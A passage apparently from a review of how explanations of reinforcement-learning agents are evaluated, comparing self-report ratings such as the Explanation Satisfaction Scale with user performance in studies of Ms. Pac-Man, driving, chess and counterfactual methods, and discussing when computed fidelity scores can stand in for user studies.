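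In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) explained what a robot still needed to learn from a person. The robot had to carry a mug of coffee upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. To learn how much each requirement mattered, the robot showed participants pairs of simulated movements and asked which they preferred. In some conditions, a message first named the feature the robot was unsure about, such as its distance from the person.

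Twelve people tried all four combinations of with or without the message and with or without a method that directed the robot's questions at the uncertain feature. After ten answers, the researchers scored the robot's preferred movements by the true reward. Both the message and the method improved the score significantly (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked better together. The message also made the questions easier to answer.

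The gain may not come entirely from people's better understanding. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot also interprets answers differently after showing the message, because it assumes that people considered only the named feature. Showing the message but keeping the usual interpretation would reveal how much of the gain comes from the participants. The researchers also told the robot which feature it had not learned properly, whereas in practice it would have to work this out and could be wrong.

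In simulations where the robot had learned only one feature poorly, the messages helped at first, but the robot's performance later declined. The answers taught it about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

### Realism and small groups

These experiments are useful because participants face some of the pressures of real use. Doctors choose doses for patients who are hard to treat, and Minecraft players have to read an explanation while they build. But in realistic tasks, participants' behavior also varies in ways researchers can't control. Two players with the same helper may gather materials in a different order, and two physicians may examine the mannequin differently. This variation makes small effects harder to detect, and suitable experts are scarce.

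The sepsis experiments show this trade-off. The computer cases took less than a minute and a half each, so 86 doctors could judge many standardised patients, but the doctors could not examine anyone or see how a treatment worked. Physicians on the simulated ward spent more than five minutes per patient, but fewer took part, and only half of them provided usable eye-tracking data. They still could not follow a patient over time or consult a full team. According to Nagendran and colleagues, an experiment in a real hospital would need too many participants to be feasible.

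Few studies test explanations by having people decide or work with an agent's help. In medicine, Nagendran and colleagues found only a limited number of evaluations with clinicians, few of them in a realistic setting. Among the experiments described here, only the one with 86 doctors gave a trained reinforcement-learning system's advice to its intended users both with and without an explanation. It tested one very simple kind of explanation and found that it had no additional influence on the doctors' prescriptions.

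## What people say they understand and what they can do

A simulated hospital ward takes a lot of work to build, so many researchers just ask people whether an explanation helped. These self-reports are usually ratings from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. They take a few minutes, work for every kind of explanation and need no answer key.

People's ratings of their own understanding tend to be more favourable than their test results. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explainable AI. Explanations had positive effects on how well people felt they understood a system, but mixed effects on how well they did in tests of their understanding.

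### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Researchers often take their questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) published in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. After working with the system and its explanations, participants rate eight statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The first is that they understand from the explanation how the system works. The others are that the explanation:

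- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful to their goals
- shows them how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust it and when not to.

People rate all eight statements based on what they believe. A supervisor who thinks the delivery robot avoids people, when it actually avoids orange vests, could honestly give every statement the top rating.

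Hoffman and colleagues validated the scale in two steps. First, 35 people at a meeting of DARPA, the US military's research agency, judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The researchers dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many participants found it confusing. They scored agreement from −1 to 1 and cited 0.50 as the lowest acceptable average. Two of the four averages they report were only 0.43, but they accepted the results because their sample was relatively large.

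Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things such as cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00 (p < 0.08). The published test statistic, 0.455, does not fit this p-value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The average of 42.75 also exceeds the published scale's maximum of 40. The volunteers must have used a different version, perhaps the draft with nine statements.

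The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements. The result therefore suggests that people rate obviously poor explanations lower, but not that they would notice a plausible false one. Neither step compared the ratings with what people could do. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to better understanding and performance, and they recommend measuring those separately. They recommend a trust questionnaire only for people who have used the system for some time.

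Many researchers write their own questions. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) reviewed 73 papers and found that only 19 used an evaluation framework shared with another paper in the sample. The review left out agents that explain their own actions, so the share may differ for reinforcement learning. Gyevnar and Towers warn that self-reports may depend on who the participants are and how the researcher words each question.

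### Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers and colleagues collected both ratings and answers to test questions from 100 people. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a game screen with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose the agent's goal from these four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

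Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, for a total of 400 answers per kind. They rated their confidence after every answer. After each set of four, they rated how easy it was to identify the goal and how well they understood the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Rated ease (1 to 5) | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
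| Text and chart of the rewards expected in the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video came first on every measure. The reward forecast had the second-best accuracy, but participants gave it the lowest ratings. They said they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but they identified only about half as many goals with the sentence.

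A rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With $d$ for the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ for the number of methods, ranking by understanding and by accuracy gives

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(0+4+1+1)}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

The methods rank in the same order on rated ease as on rated understanding, so the correlation between rated ease and accuracy is also 0.4. This figure is very uncertain because there are only four methods. Nine of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of 0.4 or more, so a random order would do so 37.5% of the time. If the reward forecast and the next-action sentence had swapped places in accuracy, the correlation would have been 0.8.

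Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports cannot determine whether an explanation is effective. Their data support a weaker claim. The highest-rated of the four methods was also the most effective, but the ratings did not show that people did little better than guess with the second-highest-rated one.

For most explanations, the researchers also found no correlation between a person's overall ratings and their accuracy. But each person answered only four questions per explanation. Someone with a true success rate of 50% would often get one or three right by luck, and this noise hides any real relation with the ratings.

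The confidence ratings are more informative because there are 1,600 of them. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, excluding the five "very unconfident" answers. With the saliency map, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. In a warehouse, a display that makes people confident without helping them could do more harm than one that confuses them.

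### Checking the Ms. Pac-Man results

People's 34.9% accuracy with the reward forecast came largely from one goal. They identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and it was the only agent with negative rewards, so they could recognize it from a minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%. With 300 answers, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. People did clearly better than chance on every goal only with the video, where accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts.

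Some participants may also have clicked through without reading. The survey checked at the start whether people understood the task, and before each set whether they understood the type of explanation, but it had no attention checks after that. If a fifth of the answers were random, an explanation that gave attentive people 60% accuracy would have a measured accuracy of 53%. People who spent longer on the questions did better, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this weak and say that slower participants were not significantly more accurate, but with 100 people a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.001. Inattention could therefore explain part of the low accuracy, but not easily why the video did so much better than the other three explanations, because the same people saw all four in random order.

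No group saw the game without an explanation. The group given the next-action sentence can partly substitute for one, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest that such a description can sometimes serve as a "No Explanation" condition. Accuracy was 24 percentage points higher with the video than with that sentence. But the video also showed the agent playing, so people may have worked out the goal just by watching. A control group that watched randomly chosen clips of the same agent would show whether selecting a similar situation helped.

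### A driving policy as a tree, a text or a program

People can also prefer one explanation but do better with another that contains the same information. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) presented the policy of a simulated car on a highway in four formats: a decision tree, a text generated from the tree, a modified text with simpler language and indentation, and a program of if-else statements.

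Each of the 231 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw one explanation format. They watched four clips and predicted what the car would do next, then predicted again with the explanation. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire, adapted from one for online services, about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use.

According to the researchers' statistical model, people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the modified text, and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Yet people rated the modified text significantly more useful than the tree. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the formats.

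Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ runs from 0.2 for "not confident" to 1 for "extremely confident". Someone who goes from a slightly confident wrong answer (−0.4) to a very confident right one (0.8) gains 1.2 points. The tree beat the modified text by 2.5 points on this score, which can range from −8 to 8. The score usefully penalises confident errors, but a person can also gain points by becoming more confident in an answer that was already right.

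The tree's advantage may not apply to everyone. People with little computer-science experience did relatively better with the modified text, and only 46 of the 231 participants reported having any. If the tree had worked worse for most of the others, it should not have scored higher overall. The statistical model may have estimated the tree's advantage at a particular level of experience rather than the average across all participants. Average scores for each format, split by experience, would show which groups did better with the tree.

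Before predicting the agent's actions, participants watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached the finish or crashed. Both videos showed the same policy. People who saw the car finish had a significantly better attitude to the "explainable agent", but they did not predict its actions significantly better. Ratings collected after an explanation can therefore reflect how the agent happened to perform.

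*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes a system that chooses an explanation format by balancing people's preferences against their performance. Participants guided a self-driving car through a simulated city, using directions that were sometimes wrong. The system explained the directions in words, as a decision tree, or as a feature map. People noticed wrong directions significantly more often when the system balanced preference and performance than when it gave them the format they liked best.

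### Sentences that sound right

Self-reports are the natural choice for researchers who want explanations to sound human. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, recorded 60 people explaining their moves aloud while playing Frogger. They used more than 2,000 of these moves and their explanations to train a neural network that generates a reason for any move. One version of the network received only the squares near the frog, and the other received the whole board.

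In the first experiment, 128 people watched five moves and rated three sentences for each: one from the network, one that three researchers had chosen as the best human explanation, and one picked at random from the recordings. They rated whether each sentence gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's sentences scored higher than the random ones and lower than the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the random sentences were easy to beat.

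In the second experiment, 65 people compared the two versions of the network. Forty-eight said the sentences based on the whole board gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 preferred the others. Many liked the longer sentences because they seemed to show planning.

These experiments show that people find the sentences plausible, but not that the sentences help anyone understand an agent. Participants saw moves made by human players, so there was no agent's policy to learn about. Some participants judged whether a sentence helped them understand by asking whether they would have given the same reason. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences do not necessarily reveal how an agent decides.

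The ratings also depended on which sentences people saw together. People rated the best human sentences lower when they saw them beside the sentences based on the whole board. A new explanation could therefore get higher ratings when tested next to a very poor one than it would on its own.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can write placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information. An example for the delivery robot is "It turned right because this was the best route." Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested such explanations on a task without a reinforcement-learning agent. Their 189 participants chose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing US Social Security pensions. One group practised without explanations, another received useful ones, such as advice to file later because the person would live long, and a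 third received placebo explanations. All three groups then took a test without help.

| Group | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Useful explanations | 2.52 years |
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 years |

People made significantly smaller errors with useful explanations than with empty ones (p = 0.0025). The advantage of useful explanations over no explanation was less certain (p = 0.07), although people given useful explanations did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.036). Yet people were equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were useful or empty. Shymanski and colleagues tested this directly and found that a difference of more than half a point on the seven-point scale was unlikely (p = 0.048).

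In the same survey, however, people who made smaller errors agreed more that the explanations had helped them understand the cases (r = −0.32 with error). Satisfaction with the assistant was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07), so a specific question about understanding may be more informative than one about satisfaction. But participants saw their error after every test answer, before they filled in the survey, so they may have inferred from good results that the explanations had helped.

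Further evidence suggests that scores on a carefully built questionnaire can be related to performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several explanation methods in a user study and combined questions about transparency, usability and whether people felt able to simulate the system into one score. This score correlated with both trust and performance. The researchers identified the three groups of questions after seeing the answers, so the result needs to be checked with new participants.

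A test of understanding can also fail to predict what people do in practice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined this outside reinforcement learning. Its "proxy tasks" are artificial tasks for human participants, not computational proxies. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that neither self-reports nor tests of people's understanding of a system predict well how much an explanation helps a team of people and AI, so researchers should measure the team's performance. This agrees with the Minecraft experiment, in which decision trees helped people who only watched but did not speed up those who were building.

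### Gyevnar and Towers's list of measures

Gyevnar and Towers propose that researchers choose from a set of behavioural measures. Some suit people looking for faults in an agent, and others suit people working with one. For each measure, the table gives a question about the delivery robot and the drawbacks Gyevnar and Towers name.

| Measure | Question about the robot | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it turn here? | Hard to use with very many actions, sometimes easy to guess, reveals little about long plans |
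| Goal | Does it aim for speed or for safety? | Needs several reward functions and an agent trained on each |
| Sub-goal | Is it heading for the lift or the charger? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for it to turn left? | Takes a lot of computing to verify the smallest change |
| Time | How long does the supervisor need to answer? | Very noisy, and not necessarily related to effectiveness in a team |
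| Team result | How many parcels do the porter and the robot deliver together? | A team can do well without an explanation |
| Conflict | How often do they block each other or start the same job? | Hard to measure |

Like next-action prediction, goal and counterfactual prediction can't be used to test explanations that contain the answer. This seriously limits their use for counterfactual explanations, which often state the change that people would have to find. Sub-goal prediction avoids the problem because an explanation can mention the next action or the final goal without revealing the sub-goal. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so a researcher may have to label the states by hand. If she labels a state "heading for the lift" because a person would be doing that, participants who make the same assumption can get full marks whether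 or not it is true of the agent.

Response time should be read alongside accuracy, because a supervisor who answers in three seconds may have understood the explanation at once or ignored it. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, correct answers took longer than wrong ones when participants saw the next-action sentence. Towers and colleagues suggest that people used the time to imagine how the action could serve each goal.

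### When self-reports are the right measure

Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect self-reports, partly because opinions affect whether people adopt a system. Supervisors can switch off a display they dislike, even if it helps them predict what the robot will do. Tambwekar and Gombolay likewise argue that developers have to balance an explanation's usefulness against people's willingness to use it. Ratings are the obvious way to measure preference, but a claim about adoption needs more evidence, because a participant who intends to keep using a display after trying it for 20 minutes may abandon it within a week. A company could measure adoption by making the display optional and counting how often supervisors open it.

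Mental workload also depends partly on how hard a task feels. Two groups of supervisors may each predict 80% of the robot's turns, one easily and the other with great effort. Accuracy would not distinguish them, and time would do so only if the second group worked more slowly. Rong and colleagues list the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, among the instruments researchers use to measure this effort.

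A trust rating measures trust directly, but a higher rating is not always better. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where justified. If the robot is reliable in the aisles but often fails at the loading dock, a good explanation should raise supervisors' trust in the aisles and lower it at the dock. Average trust could stay the same, as it did in the StarCraft II experiment, where causal explanations improved predictions but not trust. The researcher would have to ask about each place separately and compare the answers with the robot's record there.

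A developer who claims that an explanation helps people predict the robot, find its faults or make better decisions has to measure how well people perform those tasks. Ratings may not even show whether an explanation influences people, because the intensive-care doctors' ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

A study can collect ratings and test scores from the same people. If participants learn their scores before giving their ratings, as in the Social Security experiment, the ratings may reflect the scores. The researcher could ask for the ratings after the last test question, before revealing the scores.

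## Studies that ran both kinds of test

A computed score can replace a user study only if the explanations that score better also help people more. To check this, researchers have to compute scores for several explanation methods and test the same methods on people. The clearest examples are two studies of counterfactual explanations and one of saliency maps.

### Altered Pac-Man screens

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) compared two programs that alter a game screen so that the agent would choose a different action. The older program, by Olson and colleagues, had helped people identify a flawed Space Invaders agent. That program's training only indirectly required the altered screen to change the agent's action.

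GANterfactual-RL includes this requirement in its training. It sorts recorded screens into groups by the action the agent chose, and a neural network learns to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. A second network is trained to distinguish the altered screens from real ones and to predict which action each screen belongs to. The first network must also be able to restore the original screen, which discourages unnecessary changes.

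Huber and colleagues measured validity, which is the share of altered screens on which the agent takes the intended action, and calculated two scores for how little the pixels changed. GANterfactual-RL scored better than the older program on all three measures for all five agents tested. Its validity was 46% to 70%, compared with 17% to 28% for the older program. A random choice would match the intended action 20% of the time for the Pac-Man agents, which had five possible actions, and 17% of the time for the Space Invaders agents, which had six. The older program's validity was no better than about chance for four of the five agents.

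The user study used three Pac-Man agents, trained through their rewards to hunt blue ghosts, eat power pills or avoid ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five screens with the agent's action and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They got a point if they picked the right object and no wrong ones. Because the older program had such low validity, the researchers expected its screens to mislead participants into doing worse than the control group.

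| Group | People | Validity for these agents | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered screens | 30 | – | 0.80 |
| Older program | 28 | 20% to 28% | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 46% to 59% | 1.65 |

People did better with GANterfactual-RL than with the older program (p = 0.038) or with no altered screens (p = 0.001), as its validity suggested. But the older program did not mislead people, and its group scored higher than the control group, although the published result corresponds to a two-sided p-value of only about 0.09. Validity therefore ranked the two programs correctly but was a poor guide to whether the weaker one was worth showing. Similarly, in Space Invaders, people had identified the flawed agent from the older program's images even though the program's validity for that agent was 17%. Huber and colleagues think people could do this because the program rarely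 changes objects that an agent ignores, such as the flawed agent's own ship.

The advantage over the control group is less certain than its p-value suggests. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group but none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered screens, which the control group was not shown. The remaining GANterfactual-RL participants may therefore have been more diligent than the control participants.

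Higher validity also brought no benefit on the other two measures. Participants chose which agent should play for them to score more points or survive longer, and no group chose significantly better. Knowing an agent's strategy was not enough, because people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, when hunting blue ghosts can earn more points. Satisfaction was highest in the control group, at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the older program. The researchers tested only whether GANterfactual-RL raised satisfaction above the control group's level, and the one-sided p-value of 0.996 shows that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction. Some participants complained about visual errors in the altered screens, which none of the three quality scores measures directly.

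### States the agent can reach

Two pictures can look alike even though the agent would need a long time to get from one situation to the other. The other side of a shelf may be only a metre from the delivery robot, but the drive there might take half a minute. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state. The sequence should be short, consist of actions the agent is likely to take, and reliably lead to that state even if the surroundings change by chance along the way.

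RACCER and GANterfactual-RL were compared in a game where an agent has to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five grid, and trees or walls can block its line of fire. RACCER's validity was 100% and GANterfactual-RL's was 58%. All of RACCER's states were possible under the rules of the game, compared with 76% of GANterfactual-RL's.

This comparison favoured RACCER. RACCER discards every state in which the agent would not take the requested action, so its validity is always 100%. If no state is left, it gives no explanation, which happened in about a quarter of cases. In 80 of these 123 cases, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action anyway. RACCER also searches for states that are easy to reach, while GANterfactual-RL received the worst possible reachability score whenever its state did not appear in the researchers' search. Gajcin and Dusparic add that GANterfactual-RL was designed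 for images, not small grids.

In the user study, 121 people learned about two agents and predicted ten actions of each. Those who had seen RACCER's explanations got 76.2% right, and those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's got 70.9% (p = 0.0185, one-sided). The two methods differed by 42 percentage points in validity and by about five in people's accuracy. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method improved people's predictions.

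Participants also chose between the two agents, one of which avoided costly actions while the other tried to finish quickly. The RACCER group got 53% right and the GANterfactual-RL group 59%, when guessing would give 50%. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that RACCER is no better for this task. But if answers were independent, the 95% interval for RACCER's advantage would run from about −18 to +7 points. That includes the five-point advantage it had in the prediction test, so the study was too small to show that RACCER's advantage differs between the two tests.

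In both studies, the method with the higher validity helped people understand single agents better but did not clearly help them choose between agents. GANterfactual-RL did better than the other method in the first study and worse in the second, so the pattern does not depend on one unusually good method. But with only two methods in each study, the computed and human rankings would agree half the time by chance.

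### Chess puzzles

Saliency methods for chess remove a piece from the board and record how the program's evaluation of its moves changes. A simple version would mark a queen that plays no part in the chosen move, because losing a queen makes almost every move worse. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, developed a method called SARFA to prevent this. It marks a piece if removing it makes the chosen move less attractive relative to the others but hardly affects how the other moves compare with each other. The score for a piece is

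$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

where $\Delta p$ is the drop in the chosen move's relative value, and $K$, between 0 and 1, is higher the less the comparison among the other moves changes. A knight with $\Delta p = 0.4$ and $K = 0.9$ scores 0.55. A pawn with the same $\Delta p$ but a $K$ of 0.1 scores only 0.16.

To evaluate the maps automatically, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA matched the majority's choices more closely than two older methods, one by Greydanus and colleagues and one by Iyer and colleagues. Its score was 0.92, meaning that it rates a random important piece above a random unimportant one about 92% of the time. The researchers then gave 15 puzzles to each of 40 lower-rated players, with or without a saliency map.

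| Saliency map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

SARFA came first in both tests. But players solved fewer puzzles with either of the older maps than with no map, and a score that only ranks the maps against each other cannot be used to detect this. *Explain Your Move* describes the maps by Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, which contradicts its own table. It also reports no significance tests. If each condition had a quarter of the 600 answers, SARFA's advantage over no map would be about 2.9 standard errors, or less if answers from the same player tend to be similar.

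The agreement between the two tests is little evidence of fidelity. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that comparing a map with experts' markings measures whether it matches human reasoning rather than the agent's. A chess teacher who had never seen the program could mark the right pieces and get a perfect score. The teacher's markings would also help players, because someone solving a puzzle needs to know which pieces matter. A map that hints at the solution can therefore do well on both tests.

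The chess tests used Stockfish 10, which searches through possible moves and is not a reinforcement-learning agent. SARFA also produced the saliency maps in Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man study, where people identified agents' goals no better than chance.

### Fidelity scores that contradict each other

Huber and colleagues calculated fidelity scores for SARFA and four other saliency methods on four Atari games. They ran insertion tests, in which the most salient parts of a covered screen reappear first, and recorded how quickly the agent's estimate of its chosen action's advantage recovered. Black pixels covered the screen in one version and random ones in the other. These are the results for Pac-Man, where a higher score is better:

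| Saliency method | Black cover | Random cover |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| LIME (three versions) | 0.64 to 0.94 | −0.44 to −0.36 |
| RISE | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Randomly generated map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The five methods ranked in nearly opposite orders under the two covers (rank correlation −0.9). SARFA was the best method with the black cover but worse than a random map with the random cover. This seems to be because a method does well when it alters the image in the same way as the test. When Huber and colleagues changed SARFA to add noise, its score with the random cover rose to 1.12, the best of all, but its results with the black cover fell to about the level of random maps.

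Whether fidelity agrees with human results therefore depends on which fidelity score a researcher chooses. Chess players did worse with maps from Noise Sensitivity, the method by Greydanus and colleagues, than with SARFA's. The Pac-Man scores fit that result with the black cover but contradict it with the random cover.

The sanity check gave more convincing evidence of agreement between a computed test and a user study. Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the researchers randomised the last layer of the agent's network, which has the greatest influence on its decision. They traced this to the method's formula, which counts changes in the values of all actions, and largely fixed it by counting only the chosen action's value. Puri and colleagues had criticised the same feature of the formula and observed that its maps often confused chess players by marking pieces unrelated to the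 solution.

Huber's dissertation contains both this benchmark and the experiment in which saliency maps added little to policy summaries. The two can't be compared directly, because the maps in the experiment came from a different kind of saliency method. Participants with those maps scored 37% of the maximum on a test of understanding. In similar tests, people scored 55% with GANterfactual-RL and, according to Huber and colleagues, 60% with reward decomposition. The tasks differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough. The benchmark's fidelity scores could not have predicted this order, because they apply only to saliency maps.

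### Evidence from image classifiers

Saliency maps have been tested on people much more often with image classifiers than with agents. Müller's 2024 review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, covers 68 user studies, nearly all of them about classifiers or similar systems. The chess experiment with SARFA is one of the exceptions. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without explanations, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The percentages total more than 100 because one study can report different results for different conditions.

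Fourteen of the 68 studies in Müller's review compared people's performance with automated scores. Müller concludes that the two typically diverge, both for fidelity scores (citing Colin and colleagues) and for scores that compare a map with the areas people consider important (citing Nguyen and colleagues). Müller doesn't combine the results into an average correlation, so the review shows that disagreement is common but not how strongly the two are correlated.

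One likely reason is that the same maps help with some tasks and not with others. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's answers in three experiments. Saliency maps helped people notice that the classifier relied on a bias and learn how it told similar leaves apart, but did not help them understand why it confused similar classes. A single score that ignores the task can't predict both outcomes. The best method can also depend on the image. In a study by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, people recognised single objects more easily from segments selected by one method, and complex scenes more easily from segments selected by another.

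Some of the disagreement may also come from weak user studies. Only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. In an experiment by Chu and colleagues, people estimated the age of faces no less accurately with deliberately distorted saliency maps than with normal ones. If even large differences between explanations don't affect how well people do a task, the task can't be used to check whether a computed score is any good.

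This evidence comes from studies of classifiers, so it applies to agents only indirectly. Fidelity scores can leave out even more for agents, because an agent's reasons may lie in earlier or later steps, but we can't infer how much more from these studies.

### How many methods it takes to validate a proxy

To validate a proxy, a researcher would rank several explanation methods by their computed scores, rank them again by how well people do with them, and compare the two orders. With $n$ methods there are $n!$ possible orders. If the two rankings are unrelated, the probability that they are identical or exactly opposite is $2/n!$, which is the two-sided p-value for perfect agreement.

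| Methods | Possible orders | p-value for perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 33% |
| 4 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 120 | 1.7% |

Studies with two, three or four methods therefore can't reach the usual 5% limit with such a comparison, no matter how many people take part. Extra participants only make each method's human result more precise. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes GANterfactual-RL and three variants of RACCER: the original tree search, a faster evolutionary search, and one that changes the agent's past actions. Even if people ranked all four exactly as a computed score did, the p-value would be 8.3%. Five methods could meet the 5% limit only if the two rankings matched exactly, because swapping two neighbouring methods would raise the p-value to 8.3%.

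A proxy can be useful without matching people perfectly, but a weaker correlation takes more methods to detect. A researcher would need about 14 methods for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7, and about 29 for a correlation of 0.5. Noise in the user study also weakens the observed correlation. If two runs of the same user study correlated at 0.5, even a perfect proxy would on average correlate with either run at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71.

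Individual explanations are easier to compare than whole methods. An engineer could generate 60 policy summaries of the delivery robot with one program, score them all, and have supervisors predict the robot's turns from each. The result would show whether supervisors predict more accurately from higher-scoring summaries, but not whether the score is valid for comparing a summary with a decision tree or for explanations of another robot.

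The engineer should also choose the score and the human task in advance. Three computed scores and three measures of performance would give her nine correlations. If these were independent and no real relation existed, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 37%. She also needs a control condition, because a proxy that ranks explanations correctly may not reveal that some do harm, as the chess study shows.

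### Finding the reason for a disagreement

Suppose a decision tree agrees with the robot at 95 of 100 test junctions, but supervisors who use the tree correctly predict the robot's turn at only 60. To look for the reason, the engineer can record the tree's prediction, the supervisor's answer and the robot's actual turn at each junction.

If the supervisors' answers often differ from the tree's, they have misread or ignored it. The tree is faithful but hard to read, and a simpler layout or a smaller tree might help. If their answers match the tree's but the robot does something else, they have read the tree correctly and it is unfaithful to the robot. This could happen if the engineer calculated the 95% on junctions where every worker wore an orange vest, then tested supervisors on junctions where workers wore grey jackets.

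Both faults can occur together. Huber suggests this may be why saliency maps helped people less than reward bars. Scores for people's overall understanding can't separate the two faults.

The task can also be unsuitable. In the Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues, people had to know which strategy earns more points before they could choose the right agent. The researchers could test whether this was a problem by telling some participants each agent's strategy. If these participants still chose badly, better altered screens would not have helped. A task is also unsuitable if it is so easy that the control group already gets nearly everything right.

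Finally, the study may have been too small to find the benefit that the computed score predicted. Huber and colleagues planned for 28 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations 80% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations as reliably would take about 140 per group. A non-significant result in a group of 23 is therefore not enough to conclude that the computed score was wrong.
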